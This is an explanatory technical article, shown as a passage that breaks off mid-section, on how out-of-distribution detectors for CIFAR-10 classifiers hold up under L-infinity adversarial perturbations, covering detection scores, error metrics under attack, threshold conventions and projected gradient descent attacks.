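# Measuring how out-of-distribution detectors withstand L-infinity adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10

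## Out-of-distribution detectors and bounded pixel changes

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes and cannot label an image "none of these". An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector adds that option by testing whether an image resembles the classifier's training data. Images from the same distribution as that data are called inliers, while images from other distributions, showing things that are not on the list, are called outliers. A medical or driving system might use a detector to pass unfamiliar cases to a person instead of acting on a confident guess.

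Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier give the wrong class, and they can mislead a detector too. Researchers often measure these effects on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour pictures, with 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Classifiers train on 50,000 of the pictures and are tested on the other 10,000. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a neural network receives the picture as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

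### Why a classifier names a class for a house number

For an image $x$, a CIFAR-10 classifier computes ten real numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$, one per class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The ten results are positive and add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Given a photograph of a house number, the network still divides all of the probability among airplanes, cars, birds and the other seven classes, and one class gets the highest share.

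The softmax usually does not divide the probability evenly among classes when the input is unfamiliar, because the exponential grows so fast. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 5, the tenth class gets 94% of the probability, and raising that logit to 7 gives it 99%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%.

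Because the classifier's confidence is not reliable enough by itself, a detector computes a single number from the network's response, the detection score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. It accepts the image as an inlier if $S(x) > \gamma$ and rejects it otherwise. Users normally set $\gamma$ so that the detector accepts a high share of inliers, most often 95%. With inliers as the positive class, an accepted outlier is a false positive and a rejected inlier is a false negative. Two standard summary metrics are FPR95, the false positive rate at the 95% setting, and AUROC, the probability that a random inlier scores higher than a random outlier. An AUROC of 50% is chance level.

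### Four detection scores

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the oldest of the four and the simplest. The score is the top probability itself:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i F_i(x)$$

This can work even though it seems to repeat the mistake just described, because a detector only needs inliers to score *higher* than outliers, and they tend to. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of scenes, the average top probability was a misleadingly high 72%, but the AUROC was still 95%.

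**ODIN** (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) changes MSP in two ways. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is MSP. At $T = 1000$, a common choice, the exponentials are nearly linear, and the score is close to $\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$, where $\bar f$ is the mean logit. All scores then lie just above 0.1, which is harmless because only their order matters. The large temperature removes saturation. Two images with top logits far above the others both score about 1 under MSP, but ODIN still gives a higher score to the one with the larger gap.

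The second change is a small adjustment of the image before scoring:

$$\tilde x = x + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, how steeply the score rises with that value. ODIN moves every value by the same small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the score, then scores the result. Inliers' scores tend to rise more than outliers' scores, which makes the two groups easier to separate. An attacker can use the same computation to fool the detector.

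With a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) and cropped images from Tiny ImageNet as outliers, Liang and colleagues cut FPR95 from 34.7% under MSP to 4.3%. With a Wide ResNet, also convolutional, FPR95 fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. They chose $T$ and $\eta$ separately for each outlier set, using 1,000 held-out images from that set, which is impossible when the outliers are unknown in advance.

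**The Mahalanobis score** works inside the network, on the activations of its hidden layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the activations $h_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ as ten Gaussian clouds, one per class. Each cloud has its own mean $\mu_{\ell,c}$, and all ten share one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$; both come from the training images. The layer's score is the negative squared distance to the nearest cloud:

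$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top} \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \big(h_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to distance in directions where the training images vary little. The full method adds an ODIN-style adjustment of the input and a weighted sum over layers, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$, with weights from a logistic regression. Much of the benefit comes from these additions. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers, Lee and colleagues' results give an FPR95 of 67.5% for MSP, 45.5% for the bare Mahalanobis score, 13.5% for ODIN and 3.6% for the full method.

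**The energy score** goes back to the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an image as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{10} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

and use $-E(x)$ as the detection score, normally with $T = 1$. The link to MSP takes one line of algebra: $-E(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so MSP loses their overall height, and the energy score keeps it. Liu and colleagues give a pair of images as an example. A CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a real inlier and 0.99 to a house number, which leaves a threshold almost no room. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

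The example makes the method look slightly better than it is. Over six outlier sets, the energy score improved the average FPR95 of a Wide ResNet from 51.0% to 33.0%, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0% on the full set of house numbers and from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures.

All four scores are still in use. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) includes them among the 21 detectors it compares on ImageNet, a much larger dataset than CIFAR-10.

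### Outlier exposure

These scores can all read a classifier that has never met an outlier. Outlier exposure (OE) changes the classifier instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a finished classifier and continued its training on two streams of images at once: labelled inliers, and auxiliary outliers, meaning outliers for training that are disjoint from those in the test. The objective is to minimise

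$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{inliers}}\big[-\log F_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \log F_i(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all ten probabilities equal 0.1, so the network learns to give a uniform output for pictures outside its classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. After training, MSP or another score is used to detect out-of-distribution pictures.

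The auxiliary images for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. CIFAR-10 is a subset of that collection, so Hendrycks and colleagues first removed the CIFAR images. Variety in the outliers seems to matter. When the researchers used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

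OE raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 97.8% and lowered FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Liu and colleagues treat inliers as positive, so their FPR95 figures are not directly comparable. They report an average of 8.5% for a classifier with OE, against 51.0% without it. They also trained a variant with penalties that push inlier energies down and auxiliary-outlier energies up, which reached 3.3%.

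### Near and far outliers

A detector's measured performance depends heavily on the outliers used to test it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark meant to standardise these tests, splits the outlier sets for CIFAR-10 into near and far. Near outliers show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. Far outliers show digits, surfaces or scenes, and differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics.

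| Outlier set | What the images show | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | objects in 100 other classes | near |
| Tiny ImageNet | objects in 200 classes | near |
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey | far |
| SVHN | house numbers photographed from the street | far |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | far |
| Places365 | scenes of 365 kinds | far |
| LSUN, iSUN | scenes | far by the same criterion, though not in the benchmark |

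Near outliers can closely resemble inliers. CIFAR-100, for example, has a class for pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has classes for cars and trucks. Some images in the other datasets show CIFAR-10 objects, which a detector is right to accept, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also keep the categories of training outliers separate from those of test outliers. The benchmark's first version let them overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

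The grouping is still standard. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, uses the same six sets. Better models have not closed the gap between the groups. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and no attack, the detector's FPR95 is 0.00% on MNIST and 37.26% on CIFAR-100.

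### Two kinds of harm, and how small a change can cause them

All the figures so far come from unaltered images. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) examines images altered on purpose, and illustrates the danger with a car that reads traffic signs. If the camera sees a mailbox, the detector should reject it. In an outlier attack, someone changes the pixels slightly to raise the mailbox's score until the detector accepts it. The classifier must then choose some traffic sign, and if it picks "stop", the car brakes for a mailbox. In an inlier attack, the attacker lowers the score of a real stop sign, so the detector rejects it as unfamiliar and the car does not stop. On CIFAR-10, the equivalents are a house number accepted as a truck and a truck that the detector rejects. Earlier work had concentrated on outlier attacks.

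"Slightly" needs a definition. The usual one limits the largest change to any single value. Scale all 3,072 values to lie between 0 and 1, write $\delta$ for the list of changes, and allow

$$B(x,\varepsilon) = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i, \text{ and every } x_i + \delta_i \text{ lies in } [0,1]\}$$

The L-infinity norm of a list of numbers is its largest absolute value, so this set of allowed images around $x$ is called an L-infinity ball, although it is a 3,072-dimensional cube. The number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The second condition keeps the result a valid image.

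Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level here even when the channel is red, green or blue. That makes budgets easy to picture:

- $\varepsilon = 1/255$ (about 0.004) allows a change of one grey level, so a value of 120 can become 119 or 121.
- $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows 2.55 levels, which means two whole levels if the attacker has to save the image as an ordinary file.
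- $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031) allows eight levels, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

Many networks standardise each colour channel before the first layer, so a paper's budget would mean a different number of grey levels if it were stated in those standardised units. For comparison, Chen and colleagues set ODIN's own adjustment to 0.0014 for CIFAR-10, about a third of one grey level.

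A change of one grey level can matter because the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each in the direction that helps the attack. If $g_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to value $i$, the best small change moves every value by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of its slope, and the score shifts by roughly $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The two images of Liu and colleagues have negative energies that differ by 4.08. At a budget of 1/255, slopes with an average size of 0.34 would close that gap if the linear approximation holds. Practical attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps and recompute the slopes at each one.

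Calling the outcome an error assumes that the picture still shows the same thing. Chen and colleagues define a permitted change as one that preserves the meaning of the image, so an altered truck is still an inlier and an altered house number is still an outlier. In support, they tested detectors on CIFAR-10 images altered by one grey level to fool the *classifier*. The detectors rejected only 4% to 13% of these, compared with 5% of clean inliers by construction. This is mild support at best, since a detector's output cannot establish what a picture shows. A better argument is that nobody would relabel a picture of a truck because its pixel values had changed by one level in 255.

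A budget limits what the attacker can change, and a separate assumption covers what the attacker knows. Unless a study states otherwise, it assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients exactly. Few real attackers know this much, but a detector that works only while its weights are secret would fail once they leaked, and many networks' weights are already public.

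## Defining and measuring false positives and false negatives under attack

On clean images, a detector's two error rates are the share of inliers it rejects and the share of outliers it accepts. Under attack, each image has many possible altered versions, and the rates depend on which version the detector receives. Evaluations usually use the worst version within the perturbation budget.

### Error rates with a worst case inside

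For the false negative rate (FNR), this choice gives

$$\text{FNR}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{inliers}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x+\delta)\le\gamma\big]\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 if the detector rejects any version of the image in the cube $B(x,\varepsilon)$, and 0 if it accepts them all. The expectation averages these values over the inliers. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker may choose a different change for each image.

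The false positive rate (FPR) has the same form, with outliers in place of inliers and acceptance in place of rejection:

$$\text{FPR}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x+\delta)>\gamma\big]\Big]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the only allowed change is no change, and both formulas reduce to the ordinary error rates.

Chen and colleagues, whose paper also introduces a training method called ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), combine the two rates into a robust detection error:

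$$L(\varepsilon) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{FNR}(\varepsilon) + \text{FPR}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

The factor of one half comes from assuming that inliers and outliers are equally common in the test. If only one image in a hundred were an outlier, the share of wrong decisions would be 0.99 × FNR + 0.01 × FPR, so the mean is of little use for judging a system under those conditions unless both rates are reported with it.

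The detector only compares a score with a threshold $\gamma$, so the best way to get an inlier rejected is to lower its score as much as possible, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Let $S_{\text{low}}(x)$ and $S_{\text{high}}(x)$ be the lowest and highest scores that any allowed change to $x$ can produce. Then the FNR is the probability that $S_{\text{low}}(x)\le\gamma$ for a random inlier $x$, and the FPR is the probability that $S_{\text{high}}(x')>\gamma$ for a random outlier $x'$. With both images attacked, the AUROC is the probability that $S_{\text{low}}(x) > S_{\text{high}}(x')$. Since the attacks don't depend on $\gamma$, one set of attacked images can serve for every threshold.

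Nobody can compute these quantities by trying every allowed change. Even if each of an image's 3,072 values can change by at most one grey level, an attacker who saves the result as an ordinary image file has three choices for almost every value, and $3^{3072}$ has 1,466 digits. Researchers instead run an attack and count how often it succeeds. As Chen and colleagues point out, this gives only a lower bound on the true error, since a failed attack does not prove that no allowed change would have worked. A measured FNR or FPR can therefore be too low for the images tested but never too high, and the reverse holds for a measured AUROC. An upper bound on the error requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate.

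For a threshold set on clean images, the measurement has three steps:

1. Score the clean test inliers and set $\gamma$ so that 5% of the scores lie at or below it. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 of the 10,000 test images.
2. Perturb every inlier to lower its score. The share now at or below $\gamma$ is the FNR under attack.
3. Perturb every outlier to raise its score. The share now above $\gamma$ is the FPR under attack.

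### Four test conditions and two thresholds

An evaluator can attack only the inliers, only the outliers, both, or neither. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC for each tested detector under each of these four conditions.

If the threshold is set on clean inliers and then held fixed, the four conditions yield only two error rates beyond the clean ones. The FNR is computed only from inliers and the FPR only from outliers, so each changes only when its own group is attacked. Attacking both groups therefore gives the same FNR as attacking inliers alone and the same FPR as attacking outliers alone.

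Many papers report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers. If the evaluator attacks the inliers and still wants to accept 95% of them, they must recalibrate by lowering the threshold. This keeps the FNR at 5%, so any damage, including from the attack on inliers, appears as a higher FPR.

An example shows how far the two rules can diverge. Suppose clean inlier and outlier scores are normally distributed with means 3 and 0, each with standard deviation 1, and an attack moves every score by 1 towards the other group. In a normal distribution, 5% of scores lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the fixed threshold is 3 − 1.645 = 1.355. The attack lowers the inlier mean to 2, so the recalibrated threshold is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355.

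| Condition | FNR, fixed threshold | FPR, fixed threshold | FPR, recalibrated threshold | AUROC | Lowest detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 9% | 9% | 98% | 7% |
| Inliers attacked | 26% | 9% | 36% | 92% | 16% |
| Outliers attacked | 5% | 36% | 36% | 92% | 16% |
| Both attacked | 26% | 36% | 74% | 76% | 31% |

With both groups under attack, the same detector and the same attack give an FPR of either 36% or 74%, depending on a choice that a paper may mention only in passing. The 74% figure describes the same damage as the pair of 26% and 36%, but combines two kinds of error into one number.

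The recalibrated figure is 36% whether the attacker perturbs the inliers or the outliers, so it also cannot be used to tell which of the two the detector handles poorly, and each weakness needs a different fix. However, a single number makes detectors easy to rank, and it prevents a detector from looking good merely because its threshold suits one kind of attack.

A fixed threshold is closer than recalibration to what most operators would run. To recalibrate, an operator would have to know in advance that the inliers will be perturbed, and by how much. The lower threshold would also apply when there is no attack. In the example, lowering it from 1.355 to 0.355 would cut the rejection of clean inliers from 5% to 0.4%, but raise the acceptance of clean outliers from 9% to 36%.

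The last column of the table follows Chen and colleagues, who report the detection error at the threshold that minimizes it. The evaluator therefore picks the threshold after seeing the attacked scores. In the example, the best threshold lies halfway between the two means. Detection error measured this way can never exceed 50%, because a detector that accepts everything has an FNR of 0% and an FPR of 100%. At a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found a detection error of 50.00% both for MSP and for a classifier trained with outlier exposure, although their AUROCs were 10.3% and 25.1%.

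### What AUROC shows under attack

An AUROC of 10.3% is far below the chance level of 50%. On clean images it would suggest a sign error in the code, but when both groups are attacked it means that most outliers score above most inliers. In the worked example, this reversal would happen once the attack moved each group by more than 1.5.

A detector cannot benefit from the reversal by flipping its decision rule, because the attacker would then flip the direction of the attack. Comparisons with chance need care for the same reason. A detector that ignores the image and scores at random has an AUROC of 50% at any budget, so it is perfectly robust but useless. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that almost all earlier defences do worse than random at 8/255. This finding shows how much an attacker can control the score, and does not make the random detector a usable alternative.

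When AUROC stays above chance level, it tends to understate the damage from an attack. In the example, an attack on the outliers alone lowers AUROC only from 98% to 92% but raises the FPR at the fixed threshold from 9% to 36%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. FPR95 depends on the low end of the inlier scores, where attacks tend to do their damage.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, found the same pattern on real images when they gradually raised the budget of a PGD attack on their own CIFAR-10 detector. At 16 grey levels, FPR95 had doubled, but AUROC had fallen by only 6.72%. They criticise Azizmalayeri and colleagues for leaving out FPR95. The criticism seems fair, because readers can't use AUROC to calculate the share of outliers that get through unless they also know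 the shapes of the two score distributions.

### When outliers are the positive class

Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class in their work on outlier exposure, and so do some papers on attacks. This swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" compared with treating in-distribution inputs as the positive class.

| Event | Inliers positive | Outliers positive |
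|---|---|---|
| The detector rejects an inlier | false negative | false positive |
| The detector accepts an outlier | false positive | false negative |
| The threshold rejects 5% of inliers | 95% TPR, or 5% FNR | 5% FPR |

*TriScore* (2026), which presents a detector built partly on the energy score, uses the convention in the right-hand column. Its "5% FPR threshold" is the usual threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, so the 5% is the share of inliers rejected, not outliers accepted.

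Other papers report how many outliers the detector catches instead of false positives or false negatives. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji et al., 2019) reports that detectors that caught close to 85% of unmodified outliers missed up to 99.8% of perturbed ones. If inliers are the positive class, the FPR is about 15% without an attack and up to 99.8% with one.

AUROC stays the same if both the positive class and the direction of the score are reversed, because the probability of ordering an inlier and an outlier correctly does not change. FPR95 can change, because the 95% then refers to outliers caught instead of inliers accepted. In the worked example, both versions give 9% on clean images, but only because the inlier and outlier scores have the same standard deviation. If the outlier scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the same detector and images would give an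 FPR95 of 25% with inliers positive and 61% with outliers positive.

### Which images set the threshold in ALOE and ATOM

Two often-cited papers by the same five researchers use different definitions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, a paper named after its training method (adversarial training with informative outlier mining), put the maximum only into the FPR. Their FNR is the ordinary one, on clean inliers:

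$$\text{FNR} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{inliers}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{reject } x], \qquad \text{FPR}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{outliers}}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[\text{accept } x+\delta]$$

They choose the threshold on inliers and report the FPR at an FNR of 5%. Since the attacker never perturbs the inliers, resetting the threshold on the test inliers would not change it, and the published FPR reflects only the attack on outliers. In the worked example, this is the row with an FPR of 36% under either rule. The ATOM detector's score is reversed, with higher values for outliers, but that changes only the signs.

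The ALOE paper attacks both inliers and outliers, so the choice of threshold affects its results. Its main metric is FPR95, and its definition is consistent with either a threshold set on clean inliers or one reset on attacked inliers.

The layout of the results suggests that the threshold was recalibrated under attack. Chen and colleagues print FPR95, detection error and AUROC side by side under the heading "with attack". Their AUROC and detection error compare attacked inliers with attacked outliers, and the simplest reading is that FPR95 uses the same two sets of scores. If so, the lowest detection error cannot exceed half the sum of 5% and FPR95, because the FPR95 threshold is one of the thresholds over which detection error is minimized. For the ALOE detector on CIFAR-10, the detection error under attack is 14.2% and the bound is 29.5%. All nine CIFAR-10 methods in the comparison satisfy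 the inequality, but figures from a fixed threshold could satisfy it too, so recalibration is likely but not certain.

If this reading is right, FPR95 reflects two attacks in the ALOE paper and only one in the ATOM paper. Part of any difference between their figures would then come from the different tests, even at equal perturbation budgets. If the reading is wrong, the threshold is fixed and no longer holds the FNR at 5% under attack, so the ALOE figures leave out that FNR.

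### Attacking one side or both

Azizmalayeri and colleagues include the two-sided attack in their main results and say it shows how the score distributions shift, but they consider attacking only the inliers or only the outliers "more reasonable in practice". They also describe the two-sided test as much harder, since the perturbation budget has "effectively been doubled".

AUROC depends on the gap between inlier and outlier scores. A two-sided attack shifts both scores toward each other, so it can narrow the gap more than a one-sided attack does, even though no image exceeds its perturbation budget. If scores respond roughly linearly to pixel changes, and equally steeply in both groups, a two-sided attack at $\varepsilon$ narrows the gap as much as a one-sided attack at $2\varepsilon$. The match is exact in the worked example, where moving one group by 2 also gives an AUROC of 76%.

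Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested at both 4/255 and 8/255, so their figures can be used to check the claim. They scored one classifier, trained with a form of adversarial training, using OpenMax, a method that adjusts the logits with a statistical model of each class. A two-sided attack at 4/255 gave this detector an AUROC of 63.3%. One-sided attacks at 8/255 gave 61.3% when only inliers were attacked and 64.8% when only outliers were, so attacking both sides had about the same effect as doubling the budget of a one-sided attack. This did not hold for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained without attacks and scored with MSP. Its AUROC was 1.3% under the two-sided attack at 4/255, but 44.8% under the 8/255 attack on inliers and 17.2% under the 8/255 attack on outliers.

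A likely reason is that MSP scores range only from 0.1 to 1. An attack on the inliers can lower their scores to around those of the clean outliers but not far below, so the two groups overlap. If the outliers' scores are also raised, almost all of them end up above the inliers' scores. For a fragile detector, a two-sided AUROC can therefore be much lower than one would expect from doubling the budget.

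The argument for one-sided tests is that each attacker has a reason to perturb only one kind of image. Someone who wants a house number classified as a truck perturbs the house number and has no reason to alter real trucks, while someone who wants trucks rejected perturbs only the trucks. A two-sided AUROC gives the chance that a perturbed truck ranks above a perturbed house number. No decision in the system depends on that comparison, because the detector compares each image only with the threshold.

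One system can face both kinds of attacker with a single threshold, which is a reason to measure both error rates. At a fixed threshold, two one-sided attacks are enough to do this. The objection to two-sided testing applies to metrics that mix in-distribution and OOD inputs, namely AUROC and the recalibrated FPR95.

Attacking only inliers or only outliers is riskier because it can miss the more damaging attack. The ATOM paper tests only attacks on outliers. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the inliers of an ATOM detector at 8/255, AUROC fell from 98.3% to 15.6%. Attacking the outliers at the same budget lowered it to 44.7%.

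### Whether a perturbed inlier is still an inlier

The FNR formula counts every rejected inlier as an error, however much the attacker has perturbed it within the budget. This makes sense only if the perturbed image is still an inlier. Chen and colleagues define it as one, and in their test the detectors accepted most inliers that had a one-level perturbation meant to fool the classifier.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, ran a similar test but drew the opposite conclusion. They attacked a trained classifier and tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors applied to it could detect the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, their PGD attack had a budget of 8/255 and a 99.88% success rate against the classifier. Their evaluation used the attacked inliers in place of outliers, so FPR95 is the share of attacked CIFAR-10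 images that the detector accepts, and lower is better.

Chen and colleagues earlier computed the complement of the quantity that Lorenz and colleagues report. They label it "1-FPR", but in the terms used here it is an FNR. Subtracting the figures of Lorenz and colleagues from 100% puts the two studies on the same scale.

| Score | Attacked inliers rejected at 1/255 (Chen and colleagues) | Attacked inliers rejected at 8/255 (Lorenz and colleagues) |
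|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.8% | 0.7% |
| ODIN | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.1% | 52.2% |

The comparison is rough because the networks differ (a DenseNet and a ResNet-18) and the details of each score may too. Still, the direction for MSP makes sense, because an attack that raises the classifier's loss makes it confident in a wrong class, and MSP gives confident predictions inlier-like scores. With the larger budget, the AUROC for telling clean inliers from attacked ones was 43.6%, so the attacked images looked slightly more like inliers than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance to the training images in the network's feature space, rejected about half of the attacked images at 8/255.

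The two definitions of error rank these detectors in opposite orders. Lorenz and colleagues expect a detector to reject perturbed inliers, so for them the Mahalanobis score is among the few partial successes and MSP fails almost completely. If perturbed inliers still count as inliers, MSP wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of them, compared with 52% for the Mahalanobis score.

Oddly, Lorenz and colleagues adopt Chen and colleagues' definition, under which a perturbed inlier stays an inlier. They add the condition that the attack must change the classifier's attention map, which marks the regions of the image that contribute most to the classifier's output. They compute this map with a method called Grad-CAM.

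The addition does not help much. The condition only requires the two maps to differ, so almost any change that reaches the network meets it, including harmless ones. Requiring a minimum difference would miss some successful attacks. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier every time but left many of the maps nearly unchanged. The maps also depend on the network, so the same picture could meet the condition for one classifier and fail it for another.

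The better argument for flagging these images is that when the classifier mistakes a truck for a frog, sending the image to a person is preferable to acting on the label, whatever distribution the image belongs to. The idea goes back at least to the 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score for detecting both outliers and adversarial attacks. Lorenz and colleagues want every new detector tested against at least a strong attack on its classifier. They put attacks adapted to the detector at the top of their testing roadmap, but do not consider resistance to those attacks the ultimate goal.

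Li and colleagues object that treating perturbed inliers as outliers causes needless alarms. How often the alarms are needless depends on whether the attack targets the classifier or the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the classification accuracy of two adversarially trained systems under both attacks. Accuracy was 41.9% and 62.2% when the attack targeted the classifier, and 77.7% and 84.7% when it targeted the detector. The classifier would therefore have correctly labeled most inliers that an attacker perturbs to get them rejected, and rejecting them discards a correct label. The FNR is meant to capture this harm, as when a car ignores a stop sign.

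It seems best to define inliers by the content of the picture, as Chen and colleagues do, and to measure the danger of fooled classifiers separately. *TriScore* measures this danger as the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, at the threshold that rejects 5% of inliers. A truck that the detector rejects or the classifier labels correctly does not count towards this share.

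This joint rate also depends on how the attacker divides effort between the classifier and the detector. In the *TriScore* experiments, a weight λ sets how much the attack prioritizes evading the detector, and λ = 0 is a pure attack on the classifier. For Swin-T, one of the four networks tested, the pure attack produced an undetected mistake on 16.3% of inputs. The rate rose to 99.3% at λ = 0.5 but fell to 21.6% at λ = 4, presumably because the attack then mostly targeted the detector and left the classifier's answer intact. An evaluator who tried only the pure attack would have underestimated the joint rate by a factor of six.

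## Building an attack on the detector

The error rates under attack depend on how far an allowed perturbation can lower an inlier's score or raise an outlier's. Evaluators usually approximate both limits with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random allowed perturbation and improves it in small steps.

### Projected gradient descent on a score

Let $d = -1$ for an inlier, whose score the attacker wants to lower, and $d = +1$ for an outlier. The attack on an image $x$ runs as follows:

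1. Draw a random value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for each of the 3,072 changes $\delta_i$, and clip $x+\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_x S(x+\delta)$. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all 3,072 slopes.
3. Move every value by the step size $\xi$ in the helpful direction: $\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + d\,\xi\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$.
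4. Clip every $\delta_i$ to the budget, from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
5. Clip every $x_i + \delta_i$ to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is a valid image.
6. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

The two clipping operations are the "projection" in the name. If the network standardises its inputs, the standardisation belongs inside $S$, so that the budget stays in pixel units. *RODEO* (2025), which presents a detector meant to withstand attacks, uses the same update with the sign reversed, because its score is higher for outliers.

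A made-up detector for three-pixel images illustrates one full step of the attack. Its score is $S(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$, and it accepts any image that scores above 0.90. The outlier below starts with a score of 0.79. The perturbation budget is 0.03, and the step size is 0.02.

| Stage | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outlier | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Random start | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
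| Gradient step | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Clip to the budget | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Clip to valid pixels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The gradient is (3, −2, 1) everywhere, so the step raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second. The detector now accepts the outlier. No allowed change could raise the score above 0.95, because every pixel has already moved as far as the limit allows in the direction that increases it. Reversing the signs of the step could lower the same image's score to 0.61.

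For a linear score, PGD finds the true worst case. A network's gradient changes from one input to another, so PGD can stop at a local maximum while a higher one exists elsewhere in the cube. The measured error rate is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Each successful attack produces an actual image that the detector gets wrong, so an evaluator can run several attacks and count an image as an error if any of them succeeds, without overestimating the true rate.

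### The losses of Chen and colleagues

An attack can follow the gradient of $S$ itself. In the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues instead use substitute losses for the detectors based on softmax, namely MSP, ODIN and outlier exposure. For an inlier, the attack minimises the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's output:

$$\ell_{\text{in}}(x') = -\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \log F_i(x')$$

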